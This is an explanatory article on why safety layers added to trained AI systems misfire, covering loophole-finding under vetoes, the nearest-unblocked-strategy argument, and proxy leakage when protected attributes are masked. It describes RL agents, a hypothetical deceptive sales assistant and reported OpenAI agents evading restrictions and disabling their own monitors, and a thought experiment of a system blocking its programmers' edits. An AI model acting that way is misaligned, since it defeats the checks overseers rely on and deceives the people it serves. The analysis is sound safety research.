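# Unexpected behavior when rule-based safety layers are added on top of learned optimizers

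## What a safety layer changes and what it leaves alone

A safety layer is a rule, or a second model, that developers put around a trained AI system to keep it from producing certain results. Examples include a list of words that a chatbot may not print, a rule that removes applicants' sex from the data a hiring model receives, and a controller that overrides a robot's steering just before a collision. Developers like such layers because they can add one without retraining the system or even understanding it. But the system still picks whatever scores best by the standard it learned in training, and the layer only changes what data the system receives or which of its choices take effect. The combination can behave in ways the developers did not expect.

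In the Atari game Road Runner, the player steers a bird that collects seed for points and runs from a coyote. Programs that learn the game by maximizing their score tend to learn to die at a precise moment on Level 1, because they then repeat part of that level and earn more than they would on the harder Level 2. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every death on Level 1. A person watched the program play for four and a half hours and replaced each fatal move with a safe one. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "Blocker", to imitate those interventions and take over from the person.

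Deaths were rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to the level of a program with no oversight. The Blocker still stopped the usual trick, but the program had found another version of it, running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and staying there until the coyote arrived. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because that position looks unlike the others in the game. Labeling errors were also part of the problem. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, the death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden behavior was simpler, the Blocker stopped every violation.

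### Policy, objective and layer

Much of the theory describes a system like this one as acting in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving to each state after a given action, and a reward for each step. What happens next depends only on the current state and action.

In reinforcement learning, the program acts in such a process, collects rewards, and adjusts itself so that actions with good consequences become more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected return, $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\right]$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

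The policy, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The objective is the quantity that training made the policy good at raising, such as expected return for a game player or predictive accuracy for a model that scores loan applications. A safety layer sits outside the policy and changes its inputs, outputs or actions, but not the objective. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call the policy that the network computes "virtual" and the one carried out in the world "empirical". The two are identical when there is no safety layer. A veto or an output filter changes only the empirical policy, at least until further training. *FAITH* (2026), a robot-control method, lets a filter alter every action the policy proposes but adds no safety term to the task reward.

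"Learned optimizer" is used loosely here to mean any trained policy or predictor that picks what scores best on an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer on that definition, because the designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not search. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, for the same reason.

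Some networks seem to search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence suggesting search-based planning inside a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the plan inside a Sokoban network and shows that it fades after 10 to 15 squares on an oversized level. A safety layer can also cause unexpected behavior in a system that does not search. For example, a classifier that only ranks labels will return its second-ranked label once a rule removes the first.

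### Where each kind of layer sits

Feature masking removes an input, such as race or sex, before the data reaches the policy. The policy works with the remaining inputs, including any proxy variables, which are permitted inputs that carry information about the removed one.

A blocklist usually acts on a system's output. It forbids the words, outputs or strategies it lists and allows everything else. Google Photos in effect has a very short one. In 2015 the app labeled photographs of Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, and a friend as "gorillas". Eight years later, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the app still could not find photographs of actual gorillas. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) attributed this to a lasting fear of repeating the mistake, despite big advances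 in computer vision.

A screening classifier is a second model that scores each input or output and blocks those that score above a threshold. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless moves, then raising it until the program can learn the game. Both error rates also depend on which cases the classifier receives. The Blocker did well on the play it had seen, but the program then moved to a part of the screen where the Blocker did badly.

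An action veto either allows the action a policy has chosen or replaces it before execution. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a veto called a shield, which is computed from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe action after the policy chooses it.

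Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort these methods by how they treat unsafe actions:

- Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a failsafe one, or for a safe one drawn at random.
- Action projection executes the closest safe action, the $\hat{a}$ that minimizes $\mathrm{dist}(a,\hat{a})$ among the actions that pass the safety check.
- Action masking takes the unsafe actions off the menu before the policy picks.

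Under projection, the designer deliberately has the safety layer replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. This makes sense for a steering angle, where the closest angle that passes the check avoids the wall, but much less sense where the permitted action can be similar in form to the forbidden one and equally harmful.

### The masked policy

Masking has a compact formula, which Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, state as follows. Let $S(s,a)$ equal 1 if the layer allows action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if it does not. The masked policy is then

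$$
\pi^{S}(a\mid s)=
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,S(s,a')} & \text{if the layer allows at least one action in } s,\\[2ex]
\pi_{\text{default}}(a\mid s) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The top line takes the policy's probabilities for the allowed actions and scales them up so they add to 1. The bottom line covers states in which the layer forbids every action, so a default such as braking has to take over.

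Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the safety layer forbids the first. The other two rise to 0.83 and 0.17. The second action is still five times as likely as the third, because the layer does not rank the actions it allows. If the second action does the same damage as the first by another route, the rule cuts the chance of damage from 95 percent to 83 percent, not to the 25 percent its author may have expected. Alignment researchers call such a substitute the nearest unblocked strategy.

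Software usually applies the mask to the network's raw scores. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the standard method, which replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before converting scores to probabilities. If four actions are equally likely and one is masked, the other three each get a probability of one third.

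### Vetoes and penalties

Developers can also write a rule into the objective by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks it. Suppose the best permitted course of action earns $V_{\text{ok}}$, the best forbidden one earns $V_{\text{bad}}$, and the penalty is $c$. A system that maximizes the total will break the rule whenever $V_{\text{bad}}-V_{\text{ok}}>c$. If violations incur the penalty only with probability $q$, the threshold falls to $qc$. A veto, by contrast, blocks any forbidden action it recognizes, however large the gain.

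The proviso matters in Road Runner, where Saunders and colleagues also penalized the program for each attempt that the Blocker stopped. The corner trick triggered neither the block nor the penalty, because both depended on the same classifier. For that trick $q$ was close to zero, so a larger $c$ would not have helped.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Under such a penalty, a language model that must give no unsafe answers may still give a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody specified that trade. They also show that the right penalty may not exist. For example, minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, gives $x=\pi/6$. Suppose we replace the limit with a penalty and minimize $\cos x + c\sin x$ instead. For any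 $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it jumps to 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of $\cos x$. At $c=1$ the two ends tie, so no value of $c$ gives $\pi/6$. The failure occurs because this problem is not convex. Convex problems do have a correct penalty, though it may be hard to find, but neural networks rarely pose convex problems.

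Robotics experiments show the same tradeoff. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yun, Li and Azizan trained simulated vehicles to follow a path designed to stray outside the permitted lane. With a low penalty for leaving the lane, 1.8 percent of episodes were safe. With a high penalty, every episode was safe, but the vehicle kept so far from the edge that its sideways tracking error was 1.11 meters. A policy trained with a hard safety layer was also safe in every episode, and its error was 0.53 meters. *ROSARL* (2023) tries to avoid guesswork by deriving the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy minimizes its chance of reaching an unsafe state.

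Even a penalty too large to outweigh can fail, because the program has to learn to avoid it and retain what it learned. In Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues also trained programs with no veto and a penalty larger than any reward the game could give, but the violations never stopped. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. After a program had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts at forbidden moves fell to zero only when they switched learning off and made the program always take its top-ranked action.

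The veto, by contrast, works from the first step, but the policy may learn nothing about the rule. Huang and Ontañón show that the gradient, which training uses to adjust each action's score, is exactly zero for a masked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore lowers the score of a permitted action that turns out badly but leaves a forbidden action's score unchanged. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training on a resource-gathering game, the average return fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. Their mask blocked moves that the game does not accept, rather than dangerous ones, so removing it resulted in wasted turns.

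*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with several robots, a policy trained under a filter collided in 98.3 percent of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper attributes this to "action aliasing", in which the filter turns many different proposals into the same executed action. Those proposals all earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safe ones. A different learning algorithm reduced the figure to 8 percent in the same setting, so how well a policy learns to avoid collisions under a filter can vary. Designers can also combine a filter with a penalty for each override, which Krasowski and colleagues found improved training performance in their benchmarks.

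### Frozen, searching and still learning

How a layer misfires depends on what the policy can do in response, and evidence about one situation often says little about another.

A frozen policy does not learn or search. When the layer blocks its top-ranked output, it gives the next-ranked one, and the masked-policy formula fully describes the result. Such a policy cannot discover a loophole, but its second-ranked output may already be one. It also takes no account of the layer, so it may keep proposing the same forbidden action; *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites control studies that observed this. The usual drawback is clumsy behavior. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a shield added at deployment can force safe but inferior behavior in dangerous situations, and Yun and colleagues measured the effect on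 a simulated quadrotor drone. Adding their layer only after training kept every episode safe, but the drone tracked its path 41 to 45 percent worse than one trained with the layer in place.

Other policies, such as route planners and software agents that try another command when the first one fails, search for options while they run. When the safety layer blocks an action, these policies search again under the same objective and can find an option that no fixed ranking contained. They can also combine steps that are each allowed. If a veto stops any single payment above $10,000, a planner that needs to move $12,000 can make two payments of $6,000 without any retraining.

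The Road Runner program belonged to a third group, policies that keep training with the layer in place. Over millions of frames, training can strengthen any behavior that gets past the layer and earns reward. It can also help the designer. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that train with the same filter they will have in use and learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The outcome depends partly on the quality of the filter and partly on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt show that some common algorithms settle on policies that ignore the override, while others learn to avoid it when it reduces their reward.

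## Forbidden strategies and their closest substitutes

When a rule blocks a system's highest-scoring strategy, the system moves to the best one left, which may do the same damage. The Road Runner program did this when it replaced one fatal trick with another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, set out the general argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and alignment theory.

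His example is a system whose objective is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. After its programmers improve it and add computing power, it has a better model of the world and starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which it gives people heroin. The system gets slightly smarter and plans to use cocaine. The programmers then penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and the system plans research into a new drug that isn't on it.

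The programmers write a broader rule against forcibly giving anyone a psychoactive drug. The system then plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they extend the rule to machines, it plans to pay people to do it. When they extend the rule to people, it plans an advertising campaign to get the public to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers add a penalty for persuasion, the system goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Later the system becomes capable enough to prevent further edits, and it finds that it can alter people's brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

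In Yudkowsky's notation, the system's objective in round $i$ is $U_i$, and the best strategy it can find under that objective is $X_i$. The programmers dislike $X_i$, so they add a penalty term $P_i$, which gives a new objective $U_{i+1}=U_i+P_i$. The system then adopts an acceptable strategy. When it gains new options, the best strategy under $U_{i+1}$ becomes $X_{i+1}$, which is very similar to $X_i$ but falls just outside what $P_i$ penalizes.

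The problem returns when the system has more options, so good behavior before that point is weak evidence of good behavior afterward. Yudkowsky worries that commercial pressure to make current systems behave well now will encourage this kind of patching. In his example, the programmers edit the objective itself, but the argument also applies to a veto outside the policy.

### When to expect a substitute

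Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three conditions, one of which is that the system searches in a way that can lead it from a blocked strategy $X$ to a similar strategy $X'$ that meets the same criterion. If the system chose $X$ because $X$ leads to some goal, a similar strategy may well lead there too.

The domain must also contain more close substitutes for the forbidden strategy than anyone could list. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet this condition, because a designer who forbids a program to play in the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the center. Nobody can do the same for heroin, because too many other chemicals and tricks have nearly the same effect.

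The last condition is that the objective fails to capture what people value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for people to list all the good moves, but a chess program's objective can define exactly which final positions are wins, so its designers don't need to keep patching it with rules about good play.

Yudkowsky also imagines an early chess program that has the right objective but plays badly. It keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmer forbids that move, the program may move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons. A consistent error can therefore produce substitution even without a powerful search.

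Yudkowsky argues that a single broad rule, such as "make people happy, but not in a bad way", is less simple than it looks, because short words can have complicated boundaries. "Poisonous" is one word, but the molecules it covers form a very irregular set. A system that already had the full human concept of "bad" could follow the broad rule, but its designers could then have put that concept into the objective and skipped the patches. People also exploit narrow wording. When a law bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies, though Yudkowsky cautions that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

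### A worked example

Suppose a company scores an AI sales assistant on how much it sells. The assistant knows four strategies. Telling customers that an offer ends tonight, when it doesn't, scores 10. Claiming a false stock shortage scores 9.6, inventing customer reviews scores 9.1, and honestly comparing products scores 6. After an upgrade the assistant can also make images, and a faked test certificate scores 9.8. If it always takes the highest-scoring strategy that the rule allows, the results are:

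| Strategies on the blocklist | What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | False deadline | 10 |
| False deadline | False shortage | 9.6 |
| False deadline, false shortage | Invented reviews | 9.1 |
| All three lies | Honest comparison | 6 |
| All three lies, after the upgrade | Faked certificate | 9.8 |

The first ban lowers the assistant's score by only 0.4 points because the assistant switches to a different lie. A manager watching sales might wrongly conclude that honesty barely reduces them. A very small drop in performance after a ban is therefore a reason to check what replaced the banned behavior, although a harmless strategy that scored 9.6 would produce the same drop.

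Let $H$ be the harmful strategies, $G$ the harmless ones, $L$ the blocklist and $f(s)$ the score of strategy $s$. For a system that always takes the best permitted option, the list prevents harm only if

$$
\max_{s\in H\setminus L} f(s) \;<\; \max_{s\in G\setminus L} f(s).
$$

The list prevents harm only if the best harmful strategy missing from it scores below the best harmless one it still permits. The share of harmful strategies on the list doesn't matter. Suppose 100 harmful strategies all score above the best harmless one, and the list covers 99 of them. The system will use the remaining one every time. A system that picked at random from those 100 and another 100 harmless ones would cause harm half the time without the list and about 1 percent of the time with it. Full coverage is also hard to reach. If the list's author has a 99 percent chance of thinking of each harmful strategy,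 independently of the others, the chance of catching all 100 is about 37 percent.

A large enough penalty leads to the same choices as a ban. If the company subtracts points only for the false deadline, any penalty above 0.4 makes the assistant switch to the false shortage. If it penalizes all three lies equally, the penalty has to exceed 4 before the assistant chooses honesty. The upgrade undoes this too, because the faked certificate has no penalty and keeps its full 9.8 points, even if the penalty on the other three lies rises to 5,000.

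The assistant chooses a substitute by its score, not directly by its similarity to the blocked behavior. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, explains in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* why high-scoring substitutes still tend to be similar. The blocked behavior probably had a high value, since the system was attempting it. Other high-value behaviors are then likely to lie close to it, and they may be just as dangerous.

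### Eurisko and the changing rulebook

Eurisko, an early program that Lenat wrote at Stanford University and described in *EURISKO* (1983), offers a partial test. In 1981 it competed in a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player designs a fleet of ships on a budget of one trillion credits. A fleet could contain up to 100 different ships, each with about 50 parameters and some ten values per parameter, so nobody could check every design. The game's designers had modeled the problem on a computer and concluded that about 20 huge ships made the best fleet. Most entrants built something similar, and Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of that kind to start from.

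Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and armed with many small weapons. One tiny, unarmed ship was so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the battle could then start again. Eurisko also exploited a rule that each hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

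After Eurisko won, the organizers changed the rules. In a draft of the changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed abolishing repairs and making a roll of 12 always hit a fighter. Human players had also been finding loopholes. Many used robot pilots to get around the limit on pilots, so Housman proposed a more specific ban on robots. Designers also bought single batteries of many weapons that they never intended to fight with, to benefit from a rule about damage.

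Lenat told the journalist Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the 1982 tournament (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984). Eurisko won again. The new rules also had loopholes, including one that rewarded a damaged ship for sinking itself so that it would not slow the fleet. The organizers told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

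The changes removed the old winning fleet, but the search found another that the organizers had not foreseen. According to Lenat, most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armor, almost the opposite of the year before, so the new fleet was not the nearest substitute. Eurisko's general design rules survived the changes, including one that favored nearly extreme values over moderate ones. The best remaining strategy can therefore be far from the forbidden one, and a designer who guards only against strategies similar to the last failure may miss it.

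Lenat also helped Eurisko a lot. He reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, removed design rules he thought were invalid, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40 percent. The case is good evidence that patching a 200-page rulebook leaves loopholes, but weaker evidence of what the program would have found alone.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

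Programmers write patches one at a time, but a system might learn what the patches have in common. Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. More rules follow for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with cloisonné enamel. Ideally, the robot would infer that it should not break vases. Even the first rule takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

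Armstrong then considers a system whose patches forbid breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying orders from a drunk person. He asks whether it could infer from enough examples like these that it also must not imprison small children, and whether it could do so without learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples. He leaves both questions open.

One reader was more hopeful, arguing that neural networks tend to fit the simplest pattern that matches their training data, and that "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Someone pointed out in a reply that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "make them press the button" may be a simpler explanation of the rewards than "do what they want".

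Another commenter found the example artificial, because a child whose grandfather yells at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break blue ones. The commenter added that programmers who patch chatbots know how to write somewhat general rules. Armstrong later said he no longer really agreed with the post.

Examples alone may not determine which rule a system learns, as in the case of the sales assistant. All three forbidden strategies deceive customers, so a system could learn "don't deceive customers" and reject the fake certificate image. But all three are also false statements in text. A system that learned "don't write false statements" would fit the examples equally well and could still produce the image. The Road Runner Blocker learned its rule from thousands of examples and still missed the corner trick.

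If the learned rule is in a separate classifier, the certificate still scores 9.8, so the assistant will use it whenever the classifier fails to recognize it. If training builds the rule into the objective, the certificate's score falls and the assistant no longer favors it.

### Listing what is allowed

Arbital proposes forbidding every strategy by default and letting the system use only those on an allowlist written by the designer. If the sales assistant's allowlist contains only the honest comparison, the upgrade does no harm, because the faked certificate is forbidden even if the designer never thought of it.

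An allowlist also excludes good ideas. Suppose the upgrade lets the assistant draw accurate diagrams of each product, which is harmless and scores 8.5. A blocklist would permit this at once, adding 2.5 points per sale, while an allowlist would forbid it until somebody reviewed it. An oversight in an allowlist usually makes the assistant less useful and takes up a reviewer's time, whereas an oversight in a blocklist can cause harm.

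Whether it is better to allow or forbid new strategies by default depends on how bad the harm is. If a harmless new strategy gains 2.5 points and a harmful one does 100 points of damage, allowing them by default is better only when fewer than about 2.4 percent are harmful. That percentage must be measured among the strategies the system would actually use. If the most effective new strategies tend to be deceptive, a low percentage across all new strategies is weak evidence that allowing them is safe.

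An allowlist can still let harm through, because each entry usually covers many acts. "Send a product comparison" covers both honest and misleading comparisons. Yudkowsky therefore asks for conservative categories, so the designer must draw each one narrowly and give up more of the system's useful behavior. An allowlist also permits harmful combinations of approved steps, such as splitting a payment to stay under a limit.

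### Policies that do not search every option

The assistant in the example always picks the best of all its options, but real policies may not. In a comment on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize a goal minus a list of ad hoc penalties, because the design looks "totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected that they would, and that even systems designed to do what people approve of would turn out to maximize in this way once someone worked out the details.

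Developers add lists of exceptions to trained systems, as Google did with the label "gorilla". But many of those systems don't maximize an explicit goal in Christiano's sense, so the practice doesn't settle who was right.

Alex Turner makes a more detailed objection in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. The objection rests on shard theory, which treats an agent's values as many small learned influences on its decisions, or "shards". A person who values candy might have one shard that makes them grab candy when they see it and another that makes them plan to get some when they are hungry. If a few such shards changed or disappeared, the person would probably still value candy. No shard scores every possible plan, so Turner thinks it makes no sense to speak of an agent maximizing them.

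Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about how his mother evaluates his behavior. If he is clever enough, he will look for whatever she rates highest, so she has to correctly judge every plan he can imagine. Turner expects nearest unblocked strategies in this case. The other child cares about working hard. He has no reason to look for ways to fool his mother, and if he can reflect on his own thinking, he will avoid thoughts that would lead him to stop working.

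On this view, a policy that has learned to avoid deceiving customers would tend to avoid deception in general, even if its idea of deception was imperfect, so it would not go through the alternatives after a ban on false deadlines. Turner also argues that ordinary planning, which compares a few options, is far less likely to settle on a badly overrated plan than a search through every imaginable plan.

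A comment under *RL training processes create actors, not graders* distinguishes systems that only list and grade plans from systems that also represent their own grader in their model of the world. The commenter reports that Turner confirmed the objection applies only to the second kind. The sales assistant doesn't need to represent its grader to list four strategies, grade them by expected sales and move from one lie to the next.

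A limited search makes substitution rarer but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that after the ban on false deadlines, the assistant always considers the honest comparison but thinks of each of the two remaining lies in only one sale out of ten, independently. It will lie in 19 percent of sales, whereas with an exhaustive search it would lie in all of them. Over ten sales, the chance of at least one lie is 88 percent. An agent that tries again whenever a rule stops it can make many such attempts within one task.

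The learned aversion that Turner describes also has to come from training. A layer outside the policy doesn't supply it, and training with the layer in place may not either, since the usual masking method never lowers the score of a blocked action. Whether the policy's next choice is safe therefore depends largely on why it chose the blocked action. The next choice is probably fine if the blocked action was a random slip by a policy that normally avoids the harm. It may well be a variation on the blocked action if that action was the best route to something the policy pursues, or resulted from a consistent error like the chess program's.

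OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while one designed for very long tasks often kept trying. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, links this to training the model to work for long periods without giving up. If he is right, training for persistence, which OpenAI wanted, also made the model search harder for substitutes for forbidden strategies.

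In October 2026, OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents read routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. It had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). These cases are weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than the July report, because neither article describes an agent that encountered a ban and then looked for another way to achieve the same end.

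## Why hiding an input does not remove its influence

When developers remove an attribute such as sex from a predictor's data, training gives more weight to other inputs that carry the same information, much as an optimizer can replace a blocked strategy with a close substitute. Fitting the model for accuracy is enough to cause this, even without a search for loopholes.

Fairness through unawareness counts a decision as fair if the protected attribute $A$ is not an input to it. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), any predictor $\hat{Y}=f(X)$ of the outcome $Y$ meets this standard if the inputs $X$ leave out $A$. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) requires the decision $c$ to satisfy $c(x,0)=c(x,1)$ for every $x$, so two people who differ only in the protected attribute always get the same result.

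*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (Varley and Belle, 2019) describes the standard as extremely simple to guarantee. An inspector needs only the list of inputs, and nobody has to agree on how much two groups' results may differ. The standard also rules out the most obvious kind of discrimination, in which a lender charges a woman more than a man with an otherwise identical file.

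Leaving out a protected attribute, known as "unawareness", also fits some legal rules. US law uses the term "disparate treatment" for intentional discrimination and for decisions based explicitly on a protected attribute, and *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes that people often credit unawareness with avoiding it. European Union rules bar insurers from using gender to set prices. But US law also recognizes "disparate impact", in which a rule that never mentions a group still gives it worse results, and no one can tell from a list of inputs whether that has happened.

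### What an accurate predictor does instead

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give a general formula for what masking does. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the most accurate prediction for a person with inputs $x$ and attribute $a$. If the model sees only $x$, its most accurate prediction is

$$
\mu(x)=\sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P(A=a\mid X=x).
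$$

The masked prediction is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely a person with those inputs is to belong to it. If 80 percent of the applicants with a certain file are women, the prediction for that file will be 80 percent of the way from the prediction for men to the prediction for women. The weights that minimize prediction error implicitly include a guess about each applicant's sex, even though nobody programmed the model to make one.

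How much of the attribute's influence survives depends on how good that guess is, and a simple case gives an exact answer. Suppose a company trains a model on its managers' past ratings of employees. The managers marked women down by 4 points for the same work, and the ratings otherwise varied at random. Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, so that

$$
Y = dA + \varepsilon, \qquad d=-4,
$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation unrelated to sex or to any other input. The company removes $A$ and trains on the remaining inputs, which have no effect on the ratings but correlate with sex.

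Let $\hat{A}$ be the best guess of $A$ from those inputs. Since the ratings depend only on $A$, the best masked prediction is $\hat{Y}=d\hat{A}$ plus a constant. The gap between the groups' average predictions is therefore $d$ times the gap between their average values of $\hat{A}$. For an attribute that is 0 or 1, that second gap equals $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A},A)/\mathrm{Var}(A)$. The error in a best guess is uncorrelated with the guess itself, so $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A},A)=\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A})$. This gives

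$$
\text{gap after masking} \;=\; d\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A})}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} \;=\; dR^2,
$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $A$ that the remaining inputs explain.

Suppose half the employees are women and the only remaining input is $Z=2A+\text{noise}$, where the noise has a variance of 1. $Z$ might be a score for résumé wording that averages 2 points higher for women. The variance of $A$ is 0.25, the variance of $Z$ is 2 and their covariance is 0.5, so $R^2=0.5^2/(0.25\times 2)=0.5$. The masked model gives $Z$ a weight of −1, so it rates women 2 points lower on average. Removing sex from the data has cut the gap from −4 to −2 but not closed it, even though résumé wording has nothing to do with the ratings.

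Those figures are for a model that fits a straight line. A more flexible model can guess slightly better from the same score, raising $R^2$ to about 0.55 and the gap to about −2.2. Improving the model can therefore undo part of what masking achieved.

### Many weak clues

Designers often look for one obvious proxy, such as a postal code, and remove that as well. But a model can also combine many inputs that are each only weakly related to the hidden one. *Classification*, a chapter in a textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote it. A model can infer much more about a person's gender from a whole browsing history than from one such visit.

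The formula shows how quickly small differences between women and men add up. Suppose the company's model has no résumé score but has many inputs with independent noise, and women and men differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation on each.

| Number of weak proxies | Correct guesses of sex | $R^2$ | Gap after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 62% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.50 | −2.00 |
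| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.91 | −3.64 |

Masking removes nearly the whole gap when there is one proxy but less than a tenth of it when there are a thousand, even though no single input would look suspicious to a reviewer. These figures assume that the noise in each proxy is independent. If the noise in every pair of proxies had a correlation of just 0.1, $R^2$ could never exceed about 0.09, however many inputs the company added. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to the risk, so developers have to measure how well the inputs predict the attribute.

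Some proxies are hard to foresee. In *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, Charpentier (2022) describes a man who wondered whether anonymized taxi records could identify devout Muslim drivers in New York. He looked for drivers inactive during the five daily prayer times and quickly found four who might fit. A reviewer who deleted every field about religion would probably have kept the trip times.

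In most tests on common research data sets, masking changes little. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) removed gender from the Adult data set, which researchers use to practice predicting income. The models' accuracy and the disparity between men and women barely changed. *Fairway* (2020) deleted the protected columns from five data sets and found almost no change in its measures of bias.

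Results from public policy are more mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested masking in four settings. Masking made predictions about school crowdfunding and student outcomes somewhat fairer, but it didn't remove the disparity in either, and the student model lost some precision. It had no effect on models for housing safety. In a mental health program for jail inmates, removing race made the models slightly less fair on average.

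### When masking widens a gap

The $dR^2$ formula can only shrink a gap, but it assumes that the other inputs have no effect on the outcome. If they do have an effect, the protected attribute may have been correcting an error in one of them, which could explain that last result.

Suppose a college uses an admissions test $X$ to predict students' later grades $Y$. Applicants from a disadvantaged group, with $A=1$, had less coaching, so they score lower than their later grades would suggest. Let half the applicants belong to each group, and let

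$$
X=-2A+\text{noise}, \qquad Y=X+A,
$$

where the noise again has a variance of 1. The disadvantaged group averages 2 points lower on the test but only 1 point lower in grades. A model that sees both inputs adds the missing point back and predicts a gap of −1, which is correct.

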